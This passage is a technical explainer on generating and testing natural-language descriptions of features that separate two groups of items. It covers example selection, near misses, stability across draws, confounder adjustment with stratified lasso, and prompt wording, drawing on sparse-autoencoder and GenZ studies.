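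Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the strongest texts would have shown none of this. A proposer shown only extreme items can write a description that is too narrow, and a checker tested only on extreme items will then give it a good score.

Shortening the examples involves the same trade-off. The texts that activate a feature most strongly often contain words unrelated to it, so some methods trim each text to the part that activates the feature. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trimming leads to descriptions that match more of the relevant texts but also more irrelevant ones. Trimming too much can hide a property altogether. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token extracts and expected to miss features that depend on longer passages.

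Another way to avoid a narrow sample is to choose for variety. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) gives the same proposer 16 texts per feature, chosen by one of four rules. The first rule takes the strongest texts from a large collection, with no more than one per document. The second takes the 16 strongest of 64 candidate texts. The other two choose 16 of the 64 by repeatedly adding the text farthest from those already in the set. One measures distance by how few content words two texts share, and the other by how much the model's internal activity differs. The texts from the large collection are all full 64-token extracts, about 1,021 tokens per feature, so they contain more text than the 16 strongest candidates. If they led to better descriptions, the extra text might be the reason.

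### Near-miss negatives

Varied positive examples eliminate phrases that are too narrow, because each positive counts against any phrase that is false of it. *Near misses*, which are negative examples that resemble the positives, eliminate phrases that are too broad, since those phrases are true of the near misses as well.

GenZ's description of films with music by John Williams names four of the positive examples: *Return of the Jedi*, *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, *E.T.* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. All four are also fantasy or adventure films, and all four have a PG rating. Here is how three possible negatives, picked for illustration, bear on those phrases:

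| Negative film | "is a fantasy or adventure film" | "is rated PG" | "has music by John Williams" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monster's Ball* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *My Big Fat Greek Wedding* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Back to the Future* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Monster's Ball*, an adult drama, is consistent with all three phrases, so it gives the proposer no information about which is right. *Back to the Future* rules out all but the phrase about the composer. *Schindler's List*, a historical drama with an R rating and a Williams score, would also rule out the other two if shown as a positive example.

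Zhong and colleagues met a version of this problem in 2022, when they built training data for their proposer and checker. Almost any other sentence could serve as a negative for a specific description like "talks about microwaves", but a random sentence might well fit "uses past tense". They therefore wrote contrasting descriptions, such as "uses future tense", and used sentences that fit those as negatives. They did this mainly to avoid negatives that satisfied the original description, but it also made the negatives more similar to the positives. For example, a future-tense negative rules out "contains a verb" as the difference between the two groups, which a bare noun phrase would not do.

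Many prompts still use unrelated negatives. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a study of a relative of the sparse autoencoder, gives GPT-4o ten tokens that activate a feature most strongly and 15 that don't activate it at all, each with five tokens of context on either side. A feature is active on only a small fraction of text, so most tokens that don't activate it have little to do with it. Such tokens can rule out a broad description like "is a noun", but probably not "is a legal term" when the feature responds only to the names of courts.

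A description can be too broad to separate two similar topics. In one of the DBPedia results of Zhong and colleagues (2024), two of the reference topics were animals and plants, each about 7% of the texts. For both, the closest description their method found was "a specific species of plant or animal", which covered 14%. The F1 scores were 0.65 and 0.68, close to the 0.67 that a description gets when it covers all of the right topic and an equally large wrong one. Plant articles among the negatives would have ruled out this description for animals, but the fitted vector may have represented both topics, in which case the proposer described it correctly.

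Near misses belong in the test as well as in the prompt. In the 2026 activation-inversion experiment, the checker judges 20 active texts, ten silent ones and ten near misses for each feature. If a description is so broad that it fits all the active texts and near misses but none of the silent ones, the checker gets every positive right but only half the negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The same description would score 1 if all the negatives were silent texts.

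A near miss should resemble the positives in content but clearly belong to the negative group. Better candidates have a posterior near 0 and an embedding close to those of the positives. An item with a posterior of 0.45 is a poor choice because it may be on the wrong side of the split, in which case a proposer that relies on it will exclude something it should have kept. GenZ's Algorithm 2 supplies some near misses automatically, because it takes both groups from items that are identical on all earlier features.

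### Agreement and disagreement

Once a description exists, the checker's answers can also help in choosing examples. Jojic and Jojic advise mixing items on which the checker and the posterior agree with items on which they disagree. They expect this to encourage small refinements, such as changing "fearless female characters in an action movie" to "strong female leads".

One of GenZ's final descriptions, about "female-led or women-centered narratives", lists *Legally Blonde*, *The First Wives Club*, *Freaky Friday*, *The Pelican Brief* and *Lara Croft* as examples. These films show how such a change could happen. Suppose the current description is the one about fearless women in action films. The checker accepts *Lara Croft* and rejects *Legally Blonde*, a comedy about a law student, but the ratings put both in the positive group. If the prompt contained only films on which the checker and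 the ratings agree, such as *Lara Croft* in the positive group and *The Rock* in the negative group, nothing in it would show that the wording needed to change. If the positive examples were all films that the checker had rejected, the proposer might suggest "is a comedy about women", which excludes *Lara Croft*. With both kinds of example in the prompt, the new description has to fit the films the checker already classified correctly as well as those it got wrong.

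If the checker accepts a film that the ratings place firmly in the negative group, the description may need to be narrower.

Some disagreements are mistakes by the checker or noise in the target, but the thresholds remove many of the weak ones. With an error rate of 0.1, a "no" from the checker implies odds of 1 to 9 for the positive group. To reach a posterior of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the odds from the target must be 81 to 1 for the positive group. Positive examples that the checker rejected will therefore be uncommon, but those that pass the threshold will have strong support from the target.

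The advice applies only to revising a description, because the checker has not yet given any answers to disagree with for a new feature. Jojic and Jojic didn't test it separately. Their published algorithms don't use it, and instead revise the feature set by removing one description and finding another from scratch. Refining a description from mixed examples is a sensible idea, but no one has measured how often it helps.

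### How many examples, and how much is luck

For sparse-autoencoder features, the number of examples seems to matter little beyond about ten. Paulo and colleagues found that more examples led to slightly higher scores, though the activation-inversion paper describes their results as flat from 10 to 60 examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) adds that the small gain may come from descriptions becoming more general rather than more accurate. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) cites an earlier finding that extra context can even make descriptions vaguer.

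These results may not apply to films or houses. Every positive example in the sparse-autoencoder prompts activates the feature, and Paulo and colleagues also mark the active tokens and give their activation strengths. In a split made from noisy ratings, some positive examples lack the property, and nothing in the prompt marks the relevant part of an item. Extra examples should therefore help more with such a split, at least until there are too many for the proposer to handle.

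Which examples are drawn may matter more than how many are shown. Van der Ben and colleagues took the 100 strongest texts for each feature, drew ten at random, had a model describe the feature from them, and scored the description. They did this five times per feature, for around 250 features from each of two language models. They then calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means a feature gets the same score on every draw, and values below 0.5 count as poor.

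The table gives the results for the task of telling active texts from silent ones, alongside two other changes they tried:

| What changed | Smaller model (Pythia-160M) | Larger model (Apertus-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| The ten examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The proposer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of a finished description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

On this measure and two of the three others, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. The average score over all features barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the problem.

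A good part of this instability probably comes from the scoring rather than the proposer, because the test used only ten active texts and ten random silent ones per feature. The descriptions from different draws remained similar in meaning according to two automatic measures, and rewording a description changed its score very little when the test texts stayed the same. However, automatic similarity measures can miss the difference between "is about sport" and "is about a match or a player", and the experiment doesn't separate the two sources of instability. Either way, one draw of ten examples with one small test is weak evidence about a particular description.

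GenZ's film descriptions include details of the particular examples in the prompt. One is "No pre-1970 releases", followed by a note in brackets that every positive example dates from 1972 or later and that several negative ones are from the 1950s and 1960s. Another picks out films with Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt and adds that none of the negative examples star either actor. Such absences can easily occur by chance. If 5% of a group's films predate 1970, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 60% of the time. The patterns may be real, since the features were useful to Jojic and Jojic's model, but a second sample of examples would have shown, with little extra work, whether the proposer described the same patterns again.

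Some groups are too small to draw a second set of examples from. When van der Ben and colleagues required ten active texts per feature, they lost 51% of the features they could otherwise have scored in the larger model. With a group that small, it's better to show every item once, a few at a time, than to keep reusing the same extreme ones.

### A procedure for drawing examples

Nobody has compared all these rules on the same splits, so the safest course is to use several and let a separate test decide. A workable routine looks like this:

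1. Set aside the held-out items first, so that no example in a prompt can reappear in the final test.
2. Draw examples under at least three rules: the clearest cases by posterior or typicality, a sample spread over the whole range, and a purely random sample.
3. In some of the prompts, replace half of the negatives with near misses that belong firmly to the negative group.
4. Make several independent draws under each rule. Zhong and colleagues used ten in 2022. *DECODE* (2026), which diagnoses failures in automatic descriptions of features, works with three independent descriptions per feature and measures how far they agree. Its 20 examples consist of five from each quarter of the range of strengths.
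5. Shuffle the order within each group, and put the negative group first in half of the prompts, in case the proposer gives more weight to one position. A sorted list is the exception, because there the order carries information.
6. When revising a description, include examples of agreement and disagreement on both sides.
7. Pool the candidates and have the checker rank them on items that weren't in the prompts.

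The extra draws cost little compared with the checking. Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million features would cost about \$200. At their prices, having a 70-billion-parameter model check 100 texts for each of those features would cost about \$5,900. It makes sense to merge candidates that differ only in wording before checking them.

The record should let somebody else rebuild each prompt. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the collection, the number of examples and how they were selected (for instance, "top-10 from a pool of 100"), the number of draws, the name and version of the proposer, and at least one measure of stability. For a single description, it also helps to record which items were in the prompt and their order, the thresholds, and the rejected candidates. If "fearless women in action films" came only from the clearest cases and "strong female leads"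 came from the wider samples, a reader can tell from the record that the next films to check are those with female leads and no action.

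## Keeping other differences out of the contrast

Even varied and well-chosen examples can lead to the wrong description when the two groups differ in several ways at once. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues built 300 artificial problems to test this. In a typical one, the first collection is all in English and mostly about sport, the second is all in French and mostly about art, and the user wants to know how their topics differ. The description "is in English" matches the split better than "is about sport". With GPT-4 proposing descriptions and a checker choosing among them, their system gave the intended answer to 15% of the problems, and to 27% when the prompt stated what the user wanted to know.

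Testing a description on held-out items doesn't show whether it describes an unintended difference between the groups. The held-out items come from the same two groups and differ in the same ways, so if only one group is in English, the description "is in English" would get a perfect score.

A language model may also be biased towards some kinds of difference. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models labelled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. When the models labelled new texts, they showed a strong bias towards sentiment over punctuation, for instance, and instructions didn't always overcome such biases. The models were labelling texts, not describing differences, but a proposer with the same bias might write "is angry" when the real difference is the number of exclamation marks.

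Sometimes the most visible difference between two groups is a side effect of another one. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from US politics, where mentions of national parks help to predict a speaker's party. Parks aren't especially partisan, but some states have far more public land than others. The state is a *confounder*, a property related to both the split (here, party) and the description (mentions of parks) that can create a difference between the groups.

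Suppose 80% of one party's speeches come from states with large parks, compared with 40% of the other's. In those states, 10% of each party's speeches mention parks, and elsewhere 1% do. Overall, 8.2% of the first party's speeches mention parks, compared with 4.6% of the second's. Comparing only speeches from the same kind of state removes the gap.

### Matching on features the model already has

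Jojic and Jojic foresaw a related problem, which they illustrate with house prices. They imagine a GenZ model whose only feature so far is "located in Arizona desert communities". The next split may depend on swimming pools among the desert homes and on something else, such as garage size, among the rest. Five positive examples might then be two desert homes with pools and three homes elsewhere with large garages, and no short phrase would fit all five.

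Their solution, Algorithm 2, changes only where the examples come from:

1. Find the new feature's posteriors using all the items, as in Algorithm 1.
2. Sort the items into subgroups with identical values on all the earlier features.
3. Add up the prediction errors in each subgroup and choose the subgroup with the largest total.
4. Draw the positive and negative examples from that subgroup, using the usual posterior thresholds.
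5. Have the checker apply the new description to every item, inside the subgroup or not.

For a subgroup with the combination of values $c$, the total error in equation 16 of the paper is

$$T^{c} = \sum_{t \text{ in } c} \; \sum_{d} \frac{\left(y^t_d - f_d(z^t)\right)^2}{\sigma_d^2}$$

The first sum covers the items in the subgroup and the second covers the numbers in the target. Dividing by the variance $\sigma_d^2$ stops numbers that are hard to predict everywhere from dominating the total.

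This invented example uses the 428 houses in GenZ's training set and two existing features. The scaled errors average 1 over all the houses because the algorithm sets the variance to the average squared error.

| In the Arizona desert | Three-car garage | Houses | Average scaled error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 0.80 | 240 |
| 0 | 1 | 70 | 1.20 | 84 |
| 1 | 0 | 38 | 1.50 | 57 |
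| 1 | 1 | 20 | 2.35 | 47 |

Algorithm 2 chooses the first row, where the model already predicts best, because that row has by far the most houses. The predictions are worst for the 20 desert homes with large garages, but that subgroup has the smallest total. Even if the algorithm chose that subgroup, the thresholds might leave only five or six examples on each side, too few for a second independent draw.

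Favouring large subgroups makes some sense, since a feature that helps 300 houses a little can reduce the total error more than one that helps 20 houses a lot. Once the first subgroup's error has fallen far enough, the algorithm will select another. But every new feature divides the subgroups further. Ten features allow 1,024 combinations, more than twice the number of houses, and GenZ's final house model has 23 features. Its subgroups probably shrink more slowly than that suggests, because 14 of the 23 features name a location, often a single zip code, and most houses are outside any given location. The published algorithm has no minimum subgroup size. A variant could rank subgroups by average error and skip any with fewer than 30 items, which would select the subgroup in the third row.

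In the pseudocode, the predictions $f(z^t)$ already use the new feature, so the total measures the error that remains after the split, not the error the split removes. A subgroup of unpredictable houses can be selected even if the new split barely reduces its error.

Because the description is applied to every item, a linear model gives "has a swimming pool" the same weight everywhere, even if pools raise prices only in the desert. A neural network can learn that the effect depends on location. Jojic and Jojic discard any feature that is true of less than 2% of the data, so neither model can use very local descriptions, such as one that fits only eight of the 428 houses.

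Jojic and Jojic don't report results from Algorithm 1 on the houses or films, so nobody knows how much the matching contributed.

### Rare strata and reversed differences

GenZ matches on features its own model found. Xu and colleagues instead have the researcher name the properties to hold fixed, such as the time period or the policy area. These properties are *covariates*, and items with the same covariate values form a *stratum*. They aim to find descriptions that separate the two groups within strata. A method that compares the groups only across the whole collection can miss such descriptions for two reasons.

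The first is *stratum imbalance*, in which the relevant stratum is rare and larger differences elsewhere obscure the differences within it. Xu and colleagues tested this with summaries of bills from the US Congress, 1,200 in each of two groups, A and B. The bills cover three social-policy topics and three topics from government and the economy. Within each topic, all of A's bills come from one subtopic and all of B's from another. For example, A's health bills might all be about mental health and B's about the drug industry. The task is to recover the three social-policy differences.

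In the hardest version, social policy makes up 20% of A and 80% of B. Group A has 80 mental-health bills, so "is about mental health" is true of 7% of A and none of B. Each of A's government subtopics has 320 bills, or 27% of the group, and "is about government or the economy" is true of 80% of A and 20% of B. A method that looks for the largest overall differences between the groups will find the government ones first, even though "is about mental health" separates A from B perfectly among the health bills.

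The other problem is *sign reversal*, in which a difference points one way in one stratum and the opposite way in another. In their second test, five subtopics belong to A and five to B before 2011, and the two sets swap places afterwards. If all the subtopics are equally common, the share of bills about one of them looks like this:

| Period | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 20% | 0% | +20 points |
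| After 2011 | 0% | 20% | −20 points |
| Both together | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The subtopic separates the groups well in either period and not at all in the combined data.

### Two ways to adjust

Xu and colleagues extend an existing method that measures how strongly each text activates each feature of a sparse autoencoder, selects the features that best predict the group, and has a language model describe them. They change only the selection. The original method uses *lasso*, a regression that minimises

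$$\ell(y, Z\beta) + \lambda \sum_m |\beta_m|$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly the features $Z$, with weights $\beta$, predict the labels $y$. The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The method ranks the features by the size of their weights and keeps the top few.

*Interaction-lasso* adds a column for each covariate and another for the product of each feature with each covariate. With one feature $z$ and one covariate $c$, which is 1 before 2011 and 0 afterwards, the regression's score for group A (leaving out the constant) becomes

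$$\beta z + \delta c + \gamma z c$$

The feature's effect is $\beta$ after 2011 and $\beta + \gamma$ before. If $\beta = -2$ and $\gamma = 4$, the effect is −2 in the later period and +2 in the earlier one. An ordinary lasso would give the feature a single weight near zero for both periods. Interaction-lasso ranks each feature by its largest weight, whether $\beta$ or one of the $\gamma$s, and ignores the covariates' own weights.

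The extra columns make the method unstable. With 256 features and three covariates, the regression has 1,027 columns, and the bill experiments had only 1,440 training texts. Many of the product columns are almost all zeros. If a feature is active on 3% of texts and an unrelated covariate applies to 5%, their product is nonzero for about two of the 1,440. Xu and colleagues therefore expect interaction-lasso to perform poorly on rare strata.

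*Demeaned-reweighted-lasso* keeps the original columns and changes the numbers in them. It works in four steps:

1. Group the texts into strata.
2. In each stratum, subtract the average activity of each feature and the average label.
3. Weight every text by the inverse of its stratum's frequency, so that all strata count equally.
4. Run lasso on the adjusted numbers.

In the hardest version, the health stratum has 80 bills from A, labeled 1, and 320 from B, labeled 0. Subtracting the average label, 0.2, leaves A's bills with 0.8 and B's with −0.2. A feature that is 1 on mental-health bills and 0 on the others has the same values as the labels once its own average is subtracted, so it predicts them perfectly. A feature that is 1 on every health bill becomes 0 on all of them, so it no longer helps predict the labels within the stratum, although it did in the combined data because B has more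 health bills.

The covariates mark the three social-policy topics, so each of those topics forms a stratum of 400 bills, and all 1,200 government bills form a fourth. Reweighting makes each social-policy bill count three times as much as a government bill, which reduces the government bills' share of the total weight from a half to a quarter.

This method should fail when a relationship changes sign between strata, because it still gives each feature one weight for all strata. For example, a positive relationship before 2011 and an equally strong negative one afterwards cancel out.

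### Results on artificial groups of bills

Xu and colleagues ran each test ten times with different randomly chosen topics and compared the results with the known differences using two measures. For surface similarity, GPT-4.1 scored each new description 1 if it meant the same thing as the original, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was distinct. The second measure, F1, again compares the items that fit the two descriptions.

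They also ran two reference procedures. The "oracle" gives the proposer 20 texts from the correct two sides of each difference, which shows roughly how well the description step can do when the texts are perfectly selected. The "random" procedure splits 20 arbitrary texts in half and has the proposer describe the difference. It can still score points, because any description of a bill's subject may be related to the right one.

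| Method | Imbalance (20%): similarity | Imbalance (20%): F1 | Reversal: similarity | Reversal: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.716 | 0.788 |
| Demeaned-reweighted-lasso | 0.730 | 0.534 | 0.448 | 0.335 |
| The same without reweighting | 0.517 | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.398 |
| Interaction-lasso | 0.357 | 0.211 | 0.600 | 0.576 |
| Ordinary lasso | 0.393 | 0.230 | 0.484 | 0.362 |
| Random | 0.347 | 0.228 | 0.418 | 0.381 |

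With the 20% imbalance, ordinary lasso does no better than the random procedure on F1. Demeaned-reweighted-lasso more than doubles ordinary lasso's F1 and matches the oracle on surface similarity. Its F1 is still well below the oracle's, so GPT-4.1 can rate a description highly even when it applies to the wrong bills. When social policy makes up half of each group, demeaned-reweighted-lasso still has a higher F1 than ordinary lasso (0.533 against 0.394), because it directs the selection towards the strata the researcher cares about.

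Every version of this test has 1,200 social-policy bills, and only the split between A and B changes. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method works when a stratum has few items in total.

Under sign reversal, only interaction-lasso clearly improved on ordinary lasso. Its F1 must have been higher in all ten runs, since the reported *p*-value of 0.002 is the lowest the test can give with ten pairs. It may have done poorly under imbalance because it still accepts any feature with a large overall weight, so the government subtopics can fill all three places on the list. That would be a simpler explanation than instability.

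Giving the covariates to the language model did not work as well as adjusting the regression. Xu and colleagues showed 100 texts from each group to GPT-4.1, with the covariate values printed beside each text, and asked it for differences that held overall or within a stratum. Under the 20% imbalance, surface similarity was 0.057 with the covariates and 0.067 without them. Using a newer model, GPT-5.4, did not consistently improve the results.

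In the artificial tests, each method gets exactly the covariate it needs, and the researcher knows whether a reversal is present. With real data, once the checker has judged a description on every item, the researcher can calculate the gap between the groups separately in each stratum and see whether the sign changes. This won't recover a description that the selection step never found, but it will show when an overall gap is misleading.

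### Speeches and lessons

For real data, Xu and colleagues chose demeaned-reweighted-lasso because earlier work suggests that sign reversals are rare. They applied it and ordinary lasso to two collections and asked for ten descriptions from each method.

The first collection contains speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07, divided by party. The covariate is whether a speech discusses policy substantively or only covers procedure, such as scheduling. The second collection contains transcripts of school mathematics lessons, in segments of about seven and a half minutes, divided by how well the teacher deals with students' errors. The covariate is how well the teacher manages behaviour.

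Most of the descriptions were the same under both methods: eight of ten for the speeches and seven of ten for the lessons. Two experts per collection rated all the descriptions for helpfulness from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows the ratings of the descriptions that only one method found:

| Collection | Descriptions unique to each method | Ordinary lasso | Demeaned-reweighted-lasso |
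|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 2 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Lessons | 3 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Both | 5 | 2.50 | 3.10 |

The direction is the same in both collections, but each overall average comes from only ten ratings, and the sums differ by just six points.

In the lessons, the descriptions unique to ordinary lasso included handing out papers and enforcing orderly transitions, which are matters of classroom management. Those unique to the adjusted method included "prompts them to help and explain concepts to one another" and checking in with individual students. Checking in had an overall gap of 20.6 percentage points, about as large as several gaps on the ordinary list, so its absence from that list may have little to do with classroom management.

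The experts also rated whether a breakdown by covariate added to their understanding of each description. For the lessons, the adjusted method's unique descriptions scored 3.50 and ordinary lasso's scored 2.33. For the speeches, the adjusted method's scored 1.50 and ordinary lasso's scored 2.50. The adjusted method's two descriptions of the speeches were about border security and the strength of the economy, which are clearly policy subjects even without a breakdown.

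Three procedural descriptions stayed on both lists for the speeches, and all three were more common among Republicans. Demeaning removes the difference between procedural and policy speeches, but procedural speeches by Republicans can still differ from procedural speeches by Democrats. Republicans controlled both chambers in those years, and the majority largely sets the schedule, so these descriptions may reflect being in power more than being Republican.

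### Differences that nobody recorded

Control of the chambers wasn't a covariate, and Xu and colleagues stress that their methods can't identify missing covariates. Lesson topic wasn't a covariate either, and another description unique to the adjusted method, "extended classroom discussions about units of weight", is about a lesson topic rather than a way of teaching.

A difference may also be recorded too coarsely for matching to remove it. GenZ's film features include "Not released between 1995 and 2000", which is true of films from both 1972 and 2004. Matching on it leaves large differences in age. Three more of GenZ's 27 descriptions are about release dates.

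Recording more differences makes exact matches harder to find. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) measured this effect on 62,007 European Union legal texts in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on a text's subject, with a true treatment effect of 2. A simple comparison of treated and untreated texts was off by 0.29. Matching on 128 sparse-autoencoder features reduced the error to 0.03 but kept only 0.25% of the treated texts, or about a hundred. Choosing a smaller set of features raised that share only to 0.42%, but on a collection of newsgroup posts it raised the share from under 0.5% to between 5% and 82%, depending on the simulation. They could measure the error because they had set the true effect themselves. With real outcomes, they point out, researchers can't verify from data alone that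 no confounder is missing.

Even a well-matched contrast shows only an association. When students make more mistakes in a lesson, the teacher has more reasons to check in with individuals and more chances to correct errors. Check-ins and corrections may therefore increase together even if checking in does not improve the quality of the corrections.

Where researchers can intervene, they can find a large difference between association and effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares prompts with the same task, answer and length, and measures how strongly a language model's features are associated with its output. The regression weights were typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the output's sensitivity to a small change in the feature. The paper also proves that associations in such data don't generally determine the effect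 of an intervention, because an intervention can push the model's internal activity in directions that ordinary prompts never produce. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, the model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical test had ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

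## Wording the question and the answer

Even with well-matched examples, the proposer can return a phrase that the checker can't apply. One of GenZ's published film features is "Includes multiple films starring Tom Hanks". That describes a group of films, but the checker checks one film at a time, such as *Cast Away*. A usable description must be true or false of a single item, and the wording of the question partly determines whether the proposer writes one.

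### GenZ's two prompts

Jojic and Jojic first ask the proposer to describe the items and their characteristics. The film examples are bare titles, so facts about the cast, the composer or the plot have to come from the model's training. A language model produces each piece of text using everything before it as input, so the facts it has written down can influence its answer.

The model is then asked what "separates the positive group". A request to summarise the positive films might instead produce "is a Hollywood film with famous actors", which also fits most of the negative films. The model also has to think step by step and return its answer in JSON, a structured format from which a program can extract the phrase.

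*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) tests similar choices on 100 sparse-autoencoder features of restaurant reviews, with GPT-4o proposing the descriptions. F1 measures how well a description picks out texts on which the feature is strongly active from texts on which it is weakly active. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average F1 by 0.03, which could be chance, and the model sometimes returned no description. Newer models trained to reason may do better. Prompts with two separate lists of examples scored 0.06 higher than prompts with one list sorted by activation, a format similar to the one Zhong and colleagues used in 2024. This may be partly because the scoring also used two separate sets of texts.

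GenZ's checker prompt comes in two versions. In one, the model describes a single item, then returns 1 if the feature applies and 0 if not. In the other, the model receives a numbered list of items and returns the numbers of those that match. With batches of 32, checking one description against all 512 films takes 16 calls instead of 512. But every film missing from the answer counts as a 0, even if the model overlooked it.

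Neither version lets the checker answer that a description makes no sense. The crowd workers who judged texts for Zhong and colleagues in 2023 could choose "Confusing/Cannot be decided". As an example of when to choose it, their instructions paired the property "is better than group B" with a text about needing to buy a chair. In GenZ, the checker would have to answer 0 or 1 for the same pair.

### True or false of one item

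Nine of GenZ's published film descriptions begin with "Includes", followed by "many", "multiple" or "a notable number". Eleven mention the positive or negative films, but the checker is never shown these films as groups. For example, the description about Tom Hanks adds that none of the negative films feature him.

The checker therefore has to guess what such a description means for one film. If GPT-4 had taken the Tom Hanks description literally, it would have rejected every film, and GenZ would have discarded the feature as too rare. GenZ kept it, so GPT-4 presumably took the description to mean "stars Tom Hanks". Other descriptions are harder to interpret, such as "Skews toward female-led or women-centered narratives", which doesn't specify whether a film with a male and a female lead counts.

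The question may encourage this fault because it asks about a group. When Jojic and Jojic asked GPT-5 directly for yes-or-no characteristics of films, all 50 suggestions applied to single films, such as "Is animated" and "Has a female lead or co-lead driving the story". But the two requests differ in other ways, and most of GenZ's house descriptions don't have this fault even though they came from the contrast prompt.

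In 2022, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3 complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1 ...". Although "each" refers to single items, a typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which also describes the other group and would have given the checker two claims to test. They therefore blocked words such as "group" and stopped the output at the first comma or full stop, which leaves "is more positive".

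This follows a fixed rule and takes little compute, but it can cut off useful text. For example, "Mentions cats, dogs or other pets" would become "mentions cats". It also wouldn't fix "Includes multiple films starring Tom Hanks", which contains neither a blocked word nor a comma.

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues rewrote faulty answers instead. A program looked for comparative adjectives and adverbs, and GPT-3 then turned phrases like "is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms" into "includes slang or colloquial terms". The program missed group-level descriptions that had no comparative. In a comparison of airline reviews, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Only reviews of American Airlines could fit that description, however rude the other airline's staff were. Deleting the airline's name would let it apply to reviews of either airline.

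### Other faults and how to repair them

The examples in this table are shortened from published descriptions, and most of the rewrites are illustrations.

| Fault | Example | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims in one | "stars Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt" | "stars Angelina Jolie" and, separately, "stars Brad Pitt" |
| Comparison with an unseen group | "contains longer sentences than those from group B" | "has an average sentence length above 20 words" |
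| Negation | "Not animated" | "is animated", with the groups swapped |
| Over-narrow wording | "is about Napoleon" | "is about a European leader" |
| Vague wording | "mentions people" | "mentions one or more humans" |
| Restated label | "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" | "mentions rude or aggressive staff" |

Splitting a claim that has two parts lets the statistical model give each part its own weight. For example, Jolie's films may need a different correction from Pitt's. A combined claim is justified when neither part separates the groups alone, as with buyers who pay extra for new houses in the city and old houses in the country.

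Rewriting "sounds happier" as "sounds happy" can lose the difference between the two groups. If nearly all the texts in both groups sound happy, but those in one group sound slightly happier, "sounds happy" fits almost every text. A numerical threshold is better where the property can be measured, and any rewritten description needs to be checked again.

Negating a description doesn't harm the statistics, because swapping the groups only changes the model's weights, but it makes films harder to check against the description. Suppose 12 of the 512 films are animated. Under the batch prompt, the checker has to list 12 films for "is animated" but 500 for "Not animated", and GenZ would record any live-action film the checker left out as animated. Eleven of GenZ's film descriptions begin with "Not". One of them excludes "quirky/indie/cult, auteur-driven or formally experimental films", so the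 checker must rule out several loosely defined categories before answering "yes".

Making a narrow wording broader often makes it vaguer. GenZ's house features include bathrooms with "Hollywood-style bulb strip lighting above the mirror". That is easy to check, but buyers may have cared about dated bathrooms in general. "Has a dated bathroom" would cover more houses but cause more disagreement about which ones fit.

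A specific description can also predict better than a general one. For one feature of restaurant reviews, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* compares "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" with a general description about management responding to a problem or complaint. The specific description accounted for 10% of the variation in star ratings, and the general one for 0.3%.

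A prompt can rule out several of these faults. In *Search Arena* (2025), the prompt for comparing two chatbots' responses bans the models' names and words like "more common" and "frequently", and it allows only one property per bullet point. In *BehaviorBox* (2025), the prompt for describing groups of words in context lets the model answer that a group isn't coherent. GenZ's prompt doesn't, so the proposer has to propose a difference even when the split is just noise.

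A version of GenZ's question along these lines might be:

> Write one phrase that completes "This film ...". It should be true of most positive films and few negative ones. Someone who sees one film, and neither group, must be able to answer yes or no. Make a single claim, without comparisons, "not", "many" or "mostly". If no phrase fits, answer "none".

This wording is untested. Zhong and colleagues note that they didn't measure how sensitive their own system was to the phrasing of its prompts.

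### Clarity and distance from the label

A description can look clear and still lead two readers to different answers. In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) present LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD), a method built around two requirements for a description. The first, *conceptual clarity*, tests for this problem by requiring that independent annotators who see only the definition give mostly the same answers. The second, *label disentanglement*, requires that the description doesn't just paraphrase the label.

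They measure clarity with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the annotators answered independently, each saying "yes" at their usual rate. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of texts, and each says "yes" to half of them. Chance agreement is 0.5, so $\kappa = 0.8$. If each says "yes" to only 10%, chance agreement is $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$, and the same 90% agreement gives $\kappa \approx 0.44$. LFD requires a $\kappa$ of at least 0.70.

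The paper also derives what this threshold implies about errors. If both annotators make mistakes independently and at the same rate $\eta$, whichever answer is right, then

$$\eta \leq \frac{1 - \sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

A kappa of 0.70 means each annotator's error rate is at most about 8%, unless the annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

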